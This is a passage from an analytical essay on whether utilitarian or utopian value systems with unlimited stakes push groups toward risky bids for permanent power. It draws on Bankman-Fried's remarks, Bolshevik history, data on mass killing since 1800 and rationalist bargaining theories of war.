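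Cowen asked whether this would end in nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings that nobody would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence" instead. He never said outright that he would play, and he began with the sensible caveat that if both Earths were in the same universe, people from the first might have settled the second planet anyway, so a copy might not double the value. This matters at odds of 51 per cent, because the bet loses value on average if the second Earth adds less than 96 per cent as much as the first.

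Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified against him in October 2023. She said he would risk destroying the world on a coin flip if a win would make it twice as good, according to a courtroom report reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023). *Caroline Ellison Testifies That SBF's Strange Philosophy Justified Lying and Stealing* (Al-Sibai, 2023) reports that she also said he thought maximising utility was the only moral rule that mattered. The judge mentioned the coin flip when sentencing him, and *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) set that remark beside the interview. An appeals court has upheld his fraud conviction, for which he is serving 25 years (AP, 2026).

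The interview is good evidence that an intelligent and powerful person can sincerely defend such gambles. It is much weaker evidence of why he committed fraud. Many people with no interest in moral philosophy have taken customers' money, and a utilitarian who counted the depositors' losses and the damage to trust could easily have condemned what he did. He also wasn't trying to entrench anything. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, had presented him as a model of an ambitious career but withdrew its endorsement within days of FTX's collapse. One man's conduct can't show how total utilitarians generally behave, and nobody seems to have measured whether they take more risks for power than other people do.

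### Theories with a ceiling

Holding that value has an upper limit may not avoid these gambles. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the theory may still be almost linear over the small range that humanity can affect, since a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously because vast numbers of alien civilisations may well exist beyond the observable universe.

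For example, let a universe with W units of wellbeing have the value W / (W + 0.01), which is always below 1, and let one unit be everything that humanity could produce with the resources in its reach. If there are no aliens, a tenth of those resources gives a value of 0.91 and all of them give 0.99, so a group with a safe tenth should bid for the whole only if it has at least a 92 per cent chance of winning. If distant aliens already produce 1,000 units, anything humanity could add is tiny compared with the total, and a tenth of the resources adds almost exactly a tenth as much value as all of them. The break-even probability then falls to 10 per cent, even though the theory is the same and the aliens will never meet us.

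This result depends on how the curve approaches its limit. With the curve used earlier for the Homesteaders, 1 − exp(−50W), adding the aliens shrinks the value of every human gain by the same factor, so the ratio between the value of a tenth and the value of the whole doesn't change, and the threshold stays at 99 per cent. A large universe therefore makes a bounded theory linear only if humanity's whole contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. The argument also doesn't apply to the Homesteaders because they care about their own customs, not the total value of the universe.

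A theory could instead limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such theories have serious flaws. For example, they can favour one option over another that is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value. They also find that many of these theories are hard to satisfy if good and bad things count separately, each on its own flattening curve, because the good soon reaches its ceiling while a little suffering still counts heavily. On one natural version, a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars would miss more than half of the achievable value if it used a single star's worth of resources for bad ends.

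People with such a theory might be content with a tenth of the universe for their own happy societies and still want control over the rest, in case someone tortures people there. A permanent, universal ban on cruelty could give them most of what they want without a permanent ruler.

MacAskill has since developed the saturation view, which he explained in an interview with Wiblin (2026). It treats variety as valuable in itself, so further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. On this view, the best future would contain a wide range of experiences instead of endless copies of the single best life. Utilitarians who adopted it would have less reason to want the last galaxies if they ran out of new kinds of life worth creating before they ran out of space. They would also have a reason to welcome neighbours with different ideas.

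### Why many utilitarians would rather wait

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is about what is lost by delaying space settlement. A total utilitarian should find this loss appalling, since each year of delay wastes the light of a vast number of stars. Yet Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his advice that utilitarians who are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

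Suppose the reachable galaxies will remain useful for ten billion years. Waiting ten million years to settle them would then lose about a thousandth of their value. A utilitarian should accept that delay if doing so lowers the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Permanent rule by the wrong people is also an existential catastrophe under this definition, so the same argument is also a reason to avoid a hasty lock-in. But concern for safety can also favour lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world in which terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasted. An altruist who only minimised existential risk would choose the government. The paper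 argues that this is a mistake, since a certain 95 per cent of the value is worse than a 99 per cent chance of all of it. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, anyone maximising expected value should accept the authoritarian government.

MacAskill acknowledged this pressure in the interview with Wiblin. He said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power, and that he did not consider the idea insane. He opposes it because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and because the people who reach absolute power tend to be worse than average. He mentioned Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and suggested that such rulers are unlikely to improve, because people usually revise their values by dealing with others they can't command.

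His 2025 essays had argued against locking in today's best guess. In 2026 he compared what he wants to the US Constitutional Convention, which established a process for making decisions without trying to settle every outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends delaying irreversible choices where possible. It suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and major treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

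Doubt about utilitarianism itself strengthens the case for waiting. In a conversation published by Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer, MacAskill said he would choose something like classical utilitarianism if he had to pick a theory, but that he had very low confidence in it. By the earlier calculation, someone who is 10 per cent confident in a doctrine should wait unless their chance of keeping power in the meantime is below 10 per cent.

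These arguments show that a total utilitarian can consistently oppose early lock-in. However, the philosophers who made them have never had the chance to control the world. A utilitarian government that was sure of its theory and afraid of losing office could accept most of the premises and still lock in its values immediately.

### Whether such stakes could excuse atrocity

Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have both warned that people could use the value of the far future to justify terrible crimes. They are criticizing longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly criticizes the sacrifices that longtermists would demand of people alive now for even a slight improvement in humanity's long-term prospects.

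Simple arithmetic shows why the critics worry. If each of 10²² stars could support just one generation of a hundred billion people, the reachable universe could hold 10³³ lives. Raising the chance of that future by one in a trillion trillion would add a billion lives on average. A leader who believed that massacring a million people would have this effect could conclude that the massacre would do far more good than harm.

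One reply is that the leader should not be so sure that utilitarianism is true. Most other moral theories forbid massacres, and someone who took them seriously might refuse for that reason. But it isn't obvious how to weigh theories against one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a person who divides their confidence equally between one unbounded utilitarian theory and two bounded ones. A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of producing the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If the person assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three theories, the cautious plan is much better. On another plausible way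 of comparing the theories, the bold plan is far better.

Beckstead and Thomas find that if people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value across theories, giving any credence at all to a reckless theory commits them to being reckless. A doubtful utilitarian who reasons this way can therefore act much like a convinced one. Other methods of handling moral uncertainty avoid this result, for instance by limiting how much extra influence a theory gets because it implies higher stakes.

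A second reply is that some moral rules forbid atrocities whatever the stakes. Longtermists can accept such rules, since someone can care about the distant future without thinking that all means are permitted. But a strict utilitarian can accept them only if their consequences justify them.

Strict utilitarians instead answer that the leader's estimate is worthless, because nobody can tell whether a massacre would raise the odds of a good future by one in a trillion trillion or lower them by a thousand times as much. The visible effects, such as revenge, fear and government by people willing to kill, mostly suggest that it would lower them. This argument is persuasive in almost every real case, but it would not restrain someone who had good evidence that a crime would help, and it does little to restrain fanatics, who tend to believe they have such evidence.

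The remaining reply is that cooperation is a more promising route to a good future than force. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if near-best futures are a narrow target, humanity's most likely way of reaching one is for some people to come to hold roughly the right values and bargain with the rest. Even this would work only under the right conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside the possibility of people with the correct moral view imposing it by coercion, because they see no reason why such people would be more likely to win a fight. A utilitarian who accepts this should be alarmed by any general willingness to settle moral disagreements by force. The argument is less reassuring about a utilitarian faction that already has the strongest army, since that faction knows it would probably win.

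## Political movements that promise a final society

At their peak, communist parties ruled more than a third of humanity, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Their doctrine promised a classless society that would end poverty, oppression and war for good. If such a society would be perfect and last forever, almost any sacrifice to reach it seems justified.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his 2011 history of violence, the psychologist Steven Pinker condemns what he calls a "pernicious utilitarian calculus" (quoted on the blog Daughter Number Three, 2011). According to this reasoning, a utopia has infinite moral value because everyone in it is happy forever, so a few million deaths seem worthwhile to achieve it.

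The case for killing people to create a final society depends heavily on how long that society would last. Suppose a revolution in a country of 100 million people kills five million who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 200 million years of life. If it succeeds, it makes life a tenth better for everyone, which the revolutionaries count as a gain of 10 million years of life annually. If the new order has a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year, roughly the rate for ordinary constitutions, it will last 25 years on average and produce a gain of 250 million years of life. The revolution then needs an 80 per cent chance of success for its expected gain to equal the loss. If the yearly chance of collapse is only 0.01 per cent, the average gain from success rises to 100 billion years of life, and a 0.2 per cent chance of success is enough.

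### What a utopian has to believe

The argument assumes that somebody knows what the perfect society is. The philosopher Karl Popper disputed this in his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*. He describes utopians as people who think political action is rational only if it serves a final end, so they must settle on a blueprint of the ideal state before acting. But he argues that science cannot choose between ultimate ends, so supporters of rival blueprints disagree much as rival religions do, and utopians who fail to win over their competitors have to crush them.

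Popper then explains why they would also want to prevent value drift. Building a utopia takes a long time, and people's ideas tend to change during a social upheaval. If the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction. To keep the aim constant, the planners must suppress criticism and, as far as possible, stamp out all memory of competing ideals.

This is a strong argument that utopian planners will want lock-in, but it doesn't depend on the stakes being unlimited. A government with a rigid fifty-year plan for a modestly better country would have the same reason to silence critics, while one that hoped for paradise but revised its plans every few years would have less reason to.

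Popper's remedy was to fight concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, because people agree about these more easily than about ideals. He also denied that the misery of one generation could be a means to the happiness of later ones. Anyone who accepts this must reject the calculation above, whatever the numbers. The advice about concrete evils is a weaker safeguard, since the Bolsheviks won much of their support in 1917 by promising peace, land and bread.

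Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued that a perfect society is impossible even in theory because the values people live by conflict with each other. He made this argument in his lecture "The Pursuit of the Ideal" and again in a short credo of 1994, *A Message to the 21st Century* (Berlin, 2014). Complete liberty would leave the wolves free to eat the sheep, while perfect equality would require holding back the most able. Justice is not fully compatible with mercy, and knowledge can make people unhappy. We therefore have to trade some of each value for some of another, and no final arrangement can satisfy them all.

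A revolutionary could accept this and still promise a society permanently much better than the present one. The revolution in the example above made life only a tenth better, but that was enough to justify terrible odds once the improvement was expected to last. Berlin's argument works better against people who pursue one value at the expense of everything else. Someone who cares about both equality and liberty will find each further step towards perfect equality less attractive, because it takes away more liberty than the last, and so will have less reason to risk everything for the final few steps.

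The third premise is that only opponents prevent success. In *Steven Pinker on Utopian Ideologies*, Kling quotes Pinker's description of how utopians see people who refuse to cooperate as the only obstacle to an infinitely good world, and therefore as extraordinarily evil. Another post, *Commonalities in Marxist and Nazi ideology*, quotes Pinker's claim in his earlier book *The Blank Slate* that both movements saw history as a series of conflicts between groups (races for the Nazis, classes for the Marxists) and expected progress only from the victory of one group over the others.

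A bad plan can fail even after all its opponents are removed. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform Chinese farming and industry, led to a famine that killed about 30 million people. The fanaticism essay blames the famine on delusional theories about agriculture. Silencing critics of those theories could not improve the harvest, and it probably delayed the discovery that the crops were failing.

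Berlin's utopians are "truly convinced" that the ideal society is within reach. They will accept any sacrifice for it, but, like Jan Matthys at Münster, they don't think their odds are poor. The Bolsheviks are a better test of whether anyone knowingly pursued utopia at poor odds, because their leaders argued about the odds in writing.

### The uprising of October 1917

The Bolsheviks were the most radical of Russia's main Marxist parties. In his 1964 talk *The Impact of Marxism*, Berlin compares them to the Marxists in the First International, the workers' association of the 1860s. Both were small groups among many socialists, and both won. After the tsar fell in early 1917, a weak Provisional Government continued the war against Germany and promised elections to a Constituent Assembly. By September the Bolsheviks had majorities in the soviets, or workers' councils, of Petrograd and Moscow.

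The Bolshevik leader, Vladimir Lenin, was in hiding to avoid arrest and wrote to the party's Central Committee demanding an immediate uprising. The committee agreed on 10 October by ten votes to two. Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, who voted against, argued that the party could expect a third of the seats in the Constituent Assembly, perhaps more, and that its support was growing. They said the party had no right to stake its whole future on an armed uprising.

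This is very close to the offer made to the Expanders. If the Bolsheviks valued power in proportion to how much of it they had, and a third of the seats meant a third of the power, they should have risked the uprising if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success.

Lenin insisted that the party was sure to win if it acted quickly, rather than arguing that communism was valuable enough to justify a rising that would probably fail. He also warned that waiting was dangerous, because the government might surrender Petrograd to the Germans or a general might attempt a coup, as Lavr Kornilov had apparently done in August. He believed that revolution in Germany was close, so a rising in Russia would soon have help.

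Lenin, Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted the same final society and disagreed mainly about the facts. Zinoviev and Kamenev thought the uprising would probably fail and that waiting would make the party stronger, while Lenin thought the opposite. Nobody could have predicted which side each man would take just from how much he valued communism.

Lenin had one reason that came from the doctrine itself. In *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote that summer, he argued that the existing state was a tool of the propertied classes and that workers had to smash it and build their own. On this view, the party had little to lose by risking a third of the seats in a parliament. But this reasoning only makes his goal all-or-nothing, and a goal can be all-or-nothing without unlimited stakes.

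The uprising took Petrograd with little bloodshed, although fighting in Moscow lasted about a week. In the Constituent Assembly election that followed, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mainly peasant support, won considerably more. The assembly met in January 1918, and the Bolsheviks closed it after a single session. They had also resisted demands for a government of all the socialist parties, which led Kamenev, Zinoviev and several others to resign from the Bolshevik Central Committee. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries joined the government but stayed only a few months.

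Officially, the Bolsheviks planned to rule only temporarily. According to *The State and Revolution*, the workers' state would wither away once classes had disappeared. Communist society would then last without a ruler to protect it, because nobody would have a reason to overthrow it. This is an unusual kind of lock-in, and the promise of it made the party's dictatorship easy to defend as temporary. But the doctrine set no date for ending the dictatorship and left the party to judge when it was no longer needed.

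### Two retreats

Once in power, the Bolsheviks faced a German army they could not stop. Lenin wanted to accept Germany's harsh peace terms. Nikolai Bukharin and the Left Communists wanted a revolutionary war, which they hoped would inspire German workers to revolt. Leon Trotsky proposed to stop fighting without signing anything. At a meeting of party leaders in January 1918, 32 voted for revolutionary war, 16 for Trotsky's plan and 15 for Lenin's.

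The Germans resumed their advance in February and met almost no resistance. Lenin threatened to resign, and the Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with four abstentions. Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed in March, Russia gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic lands, which held at least a quarter of the old empire's population and most of its coal.

Unlimited stakes can easily justify such a surrender. Suppose communism could triumph only if the new regime survived, and the regime had a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it made peace and a 10 per cent chance if it fought. Peace would then be five times as good as war, however much communism was worth.

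The Left Communists rejected the assumption that world revolution depended on the survival of the Russian regime. Their supporters in the Moscow party leadership declared that they were prepared to lose Soviet power for the sake of the international revolution. Lenin replied in an article, "Strange and Monstrous". Both sides justified their policies by the goal of world revolution, but Lenin was willing to give up territory for it while the Left Communists were willing to risk Soviet power itself. Germany's defeat in November 1918 allowed the Bolsheviks to cancel the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, although few people could have counted on that when it was signed in March.

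The second retreat came three years later. The Bolsheviks had won most of a civil war, but industrial output had fallen to about a fifth of its pre-war level, peasants were in revolt over the seizure of their grain, and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had mutinied. In March 1921 Lenin introduced the New Economic Policy, which replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. The state kept the banks, heavy industry and foreign trade, but soon allowed private shops and small businesses. One delegate at the party congress called the policy a "peasant Brest", comparing it to the Brest-Litovsk treaty of 1918.

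The party gave up none of its political power. The same congress banned organised factions within the party, and the government arrested many of the remaining Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' old Marxist rivals. The Bolsheviks compromised over how fast to build socialism and how much private trade to allow in the meantime, but they did not offer anyone else a lasting share of control.

Both retreats also made sense for politicians who only wanted to stay in office, but Joseph Stalin's later actions give some evidence of a larger aim. In the late 1920s, when the regime was no longer close to collapse, he abandoned the New Economic Policy and forced the peasants onto collective farms. But Bukharin, who had wanted to risk everything in 1918, had by then become the policy's leading defender and believed it could lead gradually to socialism. He still had the same goal but was no longer willing to take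 such risks for it.

### Racial and national aims

Nazism fits the picture of a final and perfect society less well. It promised a better future to Germans, not to humanity, and Hitler saw history as an endless struggle between races. He planned to settle Germans in eastern Europe, but he expected their population to keep growing, so no amount of land would be enough for long.

Hitler's aim of eliminating the Jews was closer to all-or-nothing. The Nazis imagined Jews as a worldwide enemy, so they saw even small Jewish communities in other countries as a threat. They claimed to be building a Reich that would last a thousand years, but Hitler's willingness to gamble may have owed as much to temperament as to doctrine. When Hermann Göring urged him in August 1939 to stop staking everything, Hitler replied that he had done so all his life.

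The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in April 1975, come closer to Pinker's description. They emptied the cities, abolished money and tried to reach full communism faster than any other country. One of their slogans, quoted in the fanaticism essay, was "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". Angkar was their name for the party leadership. Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died.

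They also had the national aim of defending Cambodia against Vietnam and perhaps recovering land it had lost centuries earlier. In May 1978, they said on their radio station that if every Cambodian soldier killed thirty Vietnamese, the country could lose two million people, destroy Vietnam, and still have six million people left. This is a rare public example of leaders treating the deaths of a quarter of their own people as acceptable. But the reward they had in mind was victory over a neighbour, and they seem to have badly misjudged their chances. Vietnam invaded that December and drove them from the capital within two weeks.

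### Counting deaths from mass violence since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates how much mass killing such movements have caused. Althaus and co-authors identified 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these. The authors judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten. Of the other two, they attribute King Leopold II's rule in the Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

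They also classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people:

| Classified by | Group | Deaths | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Motive | Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Regime | Totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Regime | Authoritarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Regime | Democratic | under 8 million | under 3% |

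About 39 million deaths fall into neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Nearly four fifths of the deaths attributed to fanatical actors occurred under totalitarian regimes.

The paper counts only intentional killing, as evidence of what people with power are trying to do. It therefore leaves out the famine of the Great Leap Forward and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s on the view that Stalin made it worse on purpose. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt in north-western China and the Congo, the surviving records are too poor to separate deaths from violence, hunger and disease, so the totals include all three. The paper estimates that violence directly caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts.

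Some of these choices affect the headline result. The list includes the Second World War as three of its ten atrocities, so the eight fanatical cases are not eight independent events. Adjusting for world population would probably have added the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduced the eight to seven. The 69 per cent figure is fairly robust to the treatment of famines. Adding the Indian famines and the Great Leap Forward to the total, and attributing neither to fanatics, would lower the fanatical share to about 56 per cent.

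The authors say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They claim only that fanaticism was one of the few most important causes in the eight cases, though they think it was plausibly the most important cause of the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution. They also see some fanaticism in their two exceptions, in the form of colonial racism and fervent nationalism.

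Even if every classification is right, we can infer little about unlimited stakes from the data. The definition of fanaticism is based on certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence, none of which measures how much someone values a further share of the world. Leopold may have wanted each extra ton of rubber as much as the last, which would make him closer to being an Expander than a nationalist who would kill for one province and then stop. Yet Leopold counts as non-fanatical in the data, and the nationalist could count as fanatical.

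Deaths are also a poor measure of attempts at permanence. A regime can kill millions in a war without trying to lock in the future, and a successful lock-in might kill very few. A list of atrocities leaves out movements that promised a final society and never killed anyone, so it cannot show how dangerous such promises usually are. Fanaticism is also defined partly by willingness to use violence, which makes its link to mass violence partly true by definition. The paper reduces this problem by looking for three kinds of ideology (totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism and religious fundamentalism), but a regime's official creed doesn't show what its leaders believed.

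Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, uses separate data for 1800 to 2020 and models atrocities as attempts to acquire territory, with a sense of "us" and "them" adding to the motive. Religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. In this model, ideology adds to a desire for land that groups can have without hoping for a perfect society.

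### War, fear and ambition

Berlin, who admitted that he was no historian, believed that a single idea had caused the horrors of the twentieth century, and that fear, greed, tribal hatred and love of power had played only a lesser part. Many scholars of mass killing disagree. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, describes two groups of sceptics. One group argues that governments kill civilians to win wars, keep power or gain wealth, whatever their ideology. The other emphasises pressure on the killers, such as orders, routines and the example of their peers.

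Leader Maynard thinks the sceptics underrate ideology but that Popper and Berlin focused on the wrong ideas. He argues that the ideas behind mass killing mostly concern security. Hardliners portray civilians as dangerous criminals, insist that there is no alternative to killing them, and praise the killers as tough and dutiful. Stalin used this kind of language in a 1937 toast that the fanaticism essay quotes. He promised to destroy anyone whose deeds or even thoughts threatened "the unity of the socialist state", and did not describe the victims as a sad but necessary sacrifice for future happiness.

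Both accounts can be true of the same regime. People who think their state is humanity's only route to paradise will see a threat to the state as a threat to paradise, and may describe their response entirely in terms of security. But rulers with no interest in paradise also call their enemies traitors, so an observer cannot tell from the language alone which kind of ruler is speaking.

A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* was more sceptical still about the role of ideology, comparing it to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The commenter cited the Mongol conquests and European colonialism, and blamed imbalances of power. The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have believed that heaven had chosen him to rule, and that years of overwhelming American power after 1990 were unusually peaceful. Both sides agreed that ideology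 helped cause Stalin's Great Purge. The purge is hard to explain as a sensible strategy because Stalin had many of his own officers shot, and Leader Maynard notes that this left the Red Army badly weakened when Germany invaded.

Institutional collapse explains much about who gets the chance to seize power. Lenin called for a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he took office, and Hitler published his racial theories in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor. The fanaticism essay uses such cases to argue that the ideology came before the totalitarian regime. But Lenin spent most of those eleven years in exile with little influence. He got his chance only because of a disastrous war, mutinous soldiers and a government with hardly any loyal troops. Hitler, too, remained a minor politician until the Depression.

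Personal ambition and fear can also make rulers take great risks for power. According to the fanaticism essay, leaders such as Stalin, Mao and Hitler had strongly narcissistic and ruthless personalities, which makes it hard to separate their wish to rule from their devotion to a cause. Fear grows with each crime. A ruler who would be executed whether he resigned or lost a civil war has nothing left to protect by resigning, so he should fight on even if his chance of winning is tiny. He can reach that conclusion without believing in a final society, and he may have started with aims as modest as the Homesteaders'.

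## When value systems with unlimited stakes can compromise

A ruler who expects to be executed if he gives up power might still resign if his enemies offered him a safe retirement and he believed them. Movements may be able to end a war through similar deals. Fighting destroys some of what both sides want, so even two rival groups of Expanders with different ideas of a happy life should prefer to divide the world rather than fight over it.

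Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the central puzzle about war is why the two sides could not find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Showing that leaders expected to gain from fighting doesn't explain this.

### The range of deals that beat a war

Suppose groups A and B both value resources linearly. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. War costs them a and b, measured as fractions of the value of having everything. War is then worth p − a to A, which prefers any peaceful share x larger than that. B gets 1 − x from a deal and expects 1 − p − b from war, so B prefers the deal if x is less than p + b. Both prefer peace when

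p − a < x < p + b

If the odds are even and fighting itself lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, both sides prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40 to war. Diminishing returns widen this range. If both groups valued resources by the square root of the amount, each would accept anything above 16 per cent. Fearon points out that two risk-averse sides could find a deal they both preferred to war even if fighting itself did not lower either side's payoff.

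The break-even probabilities calculated earlier assumed that the safe share was fixed, but rivals who want peace can offer more. If the Expanders have a 30 per cent chance of winning and war itself reduces each side's expected value by 0.05, they will reject a tenth of the world but accept anything above 25 per cent, and rivals with linear values should be willing to give them up to 35 per cent. With the same chance of winning and the same loss from war, the Homesteaders would settle for about 0.6 per cent. Linear values raise the share needed for peace in this example, but they don't rule out a deal.

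Very large stakes can still make a deal harder to find, because a and b, the two sides' losses from war, are measured relative to the size of the prize. If a war destroys a tenth of everything, a linear group loses a tenth of the value at stake, however large the prize is. But if the war destroys a fixed number of lives or cities, that loss matters less as the prize grows. Two groups competing for 20 billion galaxies might count the ruin of the Earth as negligible. The range of deals both sides would accept would then be so narrow that they would have to agree almost perfectly on the odds of winning.

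### Disagreement about who would win

If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, their combined overestimate is p + r − 1. They can find a deal only if this is less than a + b, the sum of their costs of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, the overestimate must be less than 20 percentage points. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance, each will demand at least 55 per cent of the world. Those demands add up to more than the whole, so they will fight. Two equally overconfident groups of Homesteaders would need only 1.6 per cent each to prefer peace.

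Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning. They may disagree if each side has secrets about its own strength. Each side also has a reason to bluff, because looking strong brings better terms. Leaders may also believe their own propaganda.

Certainty makes ideological fanatics overconfident; unlimited stakes alone do not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Islamic State, which in 2014 had perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of about $2 billion. It took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its armed forces.

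### Goods and aims that resist division

The calculation assumes that the sides can split what they want in any proportion. Some things can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon replies that rivals could in principle take turns, draw lots or pay each other. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts, and the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. He thinks domestic politics is usually the real obstacle. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions, and nationalism later made it harder for governments to trade land.

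Powell (2006) argues that even when two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, there are deals both would prefer to war. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. But the loser would still have an army, so the agreement is useless unless someone can enforce it.

Indivisibility is a problem for movements with all-or-nothing goals, but it doesn't follow from linear stakes.

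Some groups want to stop their rivals from living as they do. If A thinks each unit of resources in B's hands is as bad as a unit in its own hands is good, and B feels the same about A, the range in the first example narrows to between 45:55 and 55:45, but both still prefer a deal. Two other attitudes can eliminate the range, and neither requires unlimited stakes. The range disappears if each side thinks that even one surviving community of the other kind ruins everything, because then no division is better than defeat. It can also disappear if a group enjoys fighting or thinks it holy, as the fanaticism essay suggests some fanatics do. If A counts war as a benefit of 0.1 and B counts it as a harm of 0.05, A will demand more than 60 per cent while B will concede at most 55.

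When the stakes are infinite, believers who always choose the better chance of salvation won't accept any sum of money to reduce it. But they may still bargain over whatever they think affects salvation. Suppose two churches each want to save as many souls as possible, and each believes that only the children it raises can be saved. They could divide the children between them. If each had an even chance of winning a war for all the children, each should accept half and refuse anything less. The war's deaths and destruction would matter only as a tie-breaker, so an even split is the only deal both would accept, and even a slight disagreement about the odds can lead to war.

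The bargaining range reopens if the war itself would cause souls to be lost. Castellio argued that persecution makes outsiders hate the gospel, which is a reason to think it would. And some believers who see the stakes as infinite, such as the Amish, want very little from their rivals.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but in a year A's chance of winning a war will fall to 20 per cent. War would destroy the equivalent of 10 per cent of the world's value for each side, so fighting now is worth 40 per cent to A. B offers A 45 per cent of the world forever, which both would prefer to an immediate war. But in a year, B would rather fight than leave A with more than 30 per cent, so A cannot trust the offer and should attack at once. Fearon uses this kind of reasoning to explain preventive war, and Powell emphasises that large, rapid shifts in power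 cause the problem.

B could try to compensate A in advance by giving it nearly everything for the coming year. An impatient group might accept, but one good year is worth almost nothing to a group that cares equally about every future century, so patience makes the problem worse. Patience can also help, because groups that expect to deal with each other for centuries have more to lose by cheating. But that restraint disappears when one side has a chance to win permanently, since it will never need the other's trust again.

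Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* explains why even making peace can be risky. A side that accepts an offer may reveal that it would have accepted a worse one. If its opponent can then withdraw the offer and demand more, both sides may fight for a long time without making serious proposals.

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argues that indivisible issues and long time horizons may explain a meaningful share of the violence since the end of the Cold War. She connects both to nationalism and religious belief, and uses Russia's two wars in Chechnya as an illustration. Her research also suggests that religious civil wars are harder to end. According to her figures, cited in Bibbins Sedaca's *Syria*, religious civil wars last 105 months on average and recur 26 per cent of the time, compared with 81 months and 12 per cent for other civil wars.

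We would expect those figures if people find it hard to bargain over eternal stakes, but there are other explanations. *Getting Religion?* sets out Toft's theory of "religious outbidding", in which leaders in danger of losing power make religious appeals to improve their chances of survival. A war could then take on a religious character because leaders are politically weak.

Researchers also disagree about whether religion makes civil wars more likely to start. *Getting Religion Wrong* (Bormann, Cederman and Vogt, 2024) finds that religious divisions between ethnic groups are no more likely than linguistic ones to lead to armed conflict. It replies to Toft's *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars* (2021), which lists 41 wars with religion at their centre. By Toft's own documentation, the role of religion was ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. In Iraq after 2003, for example, the insurgents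 included supporters of the old regime, nationalists and tribal groups as well as Islamists. Bormann and colleagues don't examine how long wars last, so findings about duration could stand even if they are right about how wars begin. Neither side measured whether the fighters believed that anything infinite was at stake.

### Offering money for something sacred

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react when someone tries to buy a concession on a sacred value. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

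All the participants opposed the concessions in question. The researchers called participants absolutists if they would refuse a concession however much it benefited their people. Forty-six per cent of the settlers were absolutists about giving up any of the Land of Israel, and 54 per cent of the students were absolutists about Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes. About four fifths of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

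Each participant responded to a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

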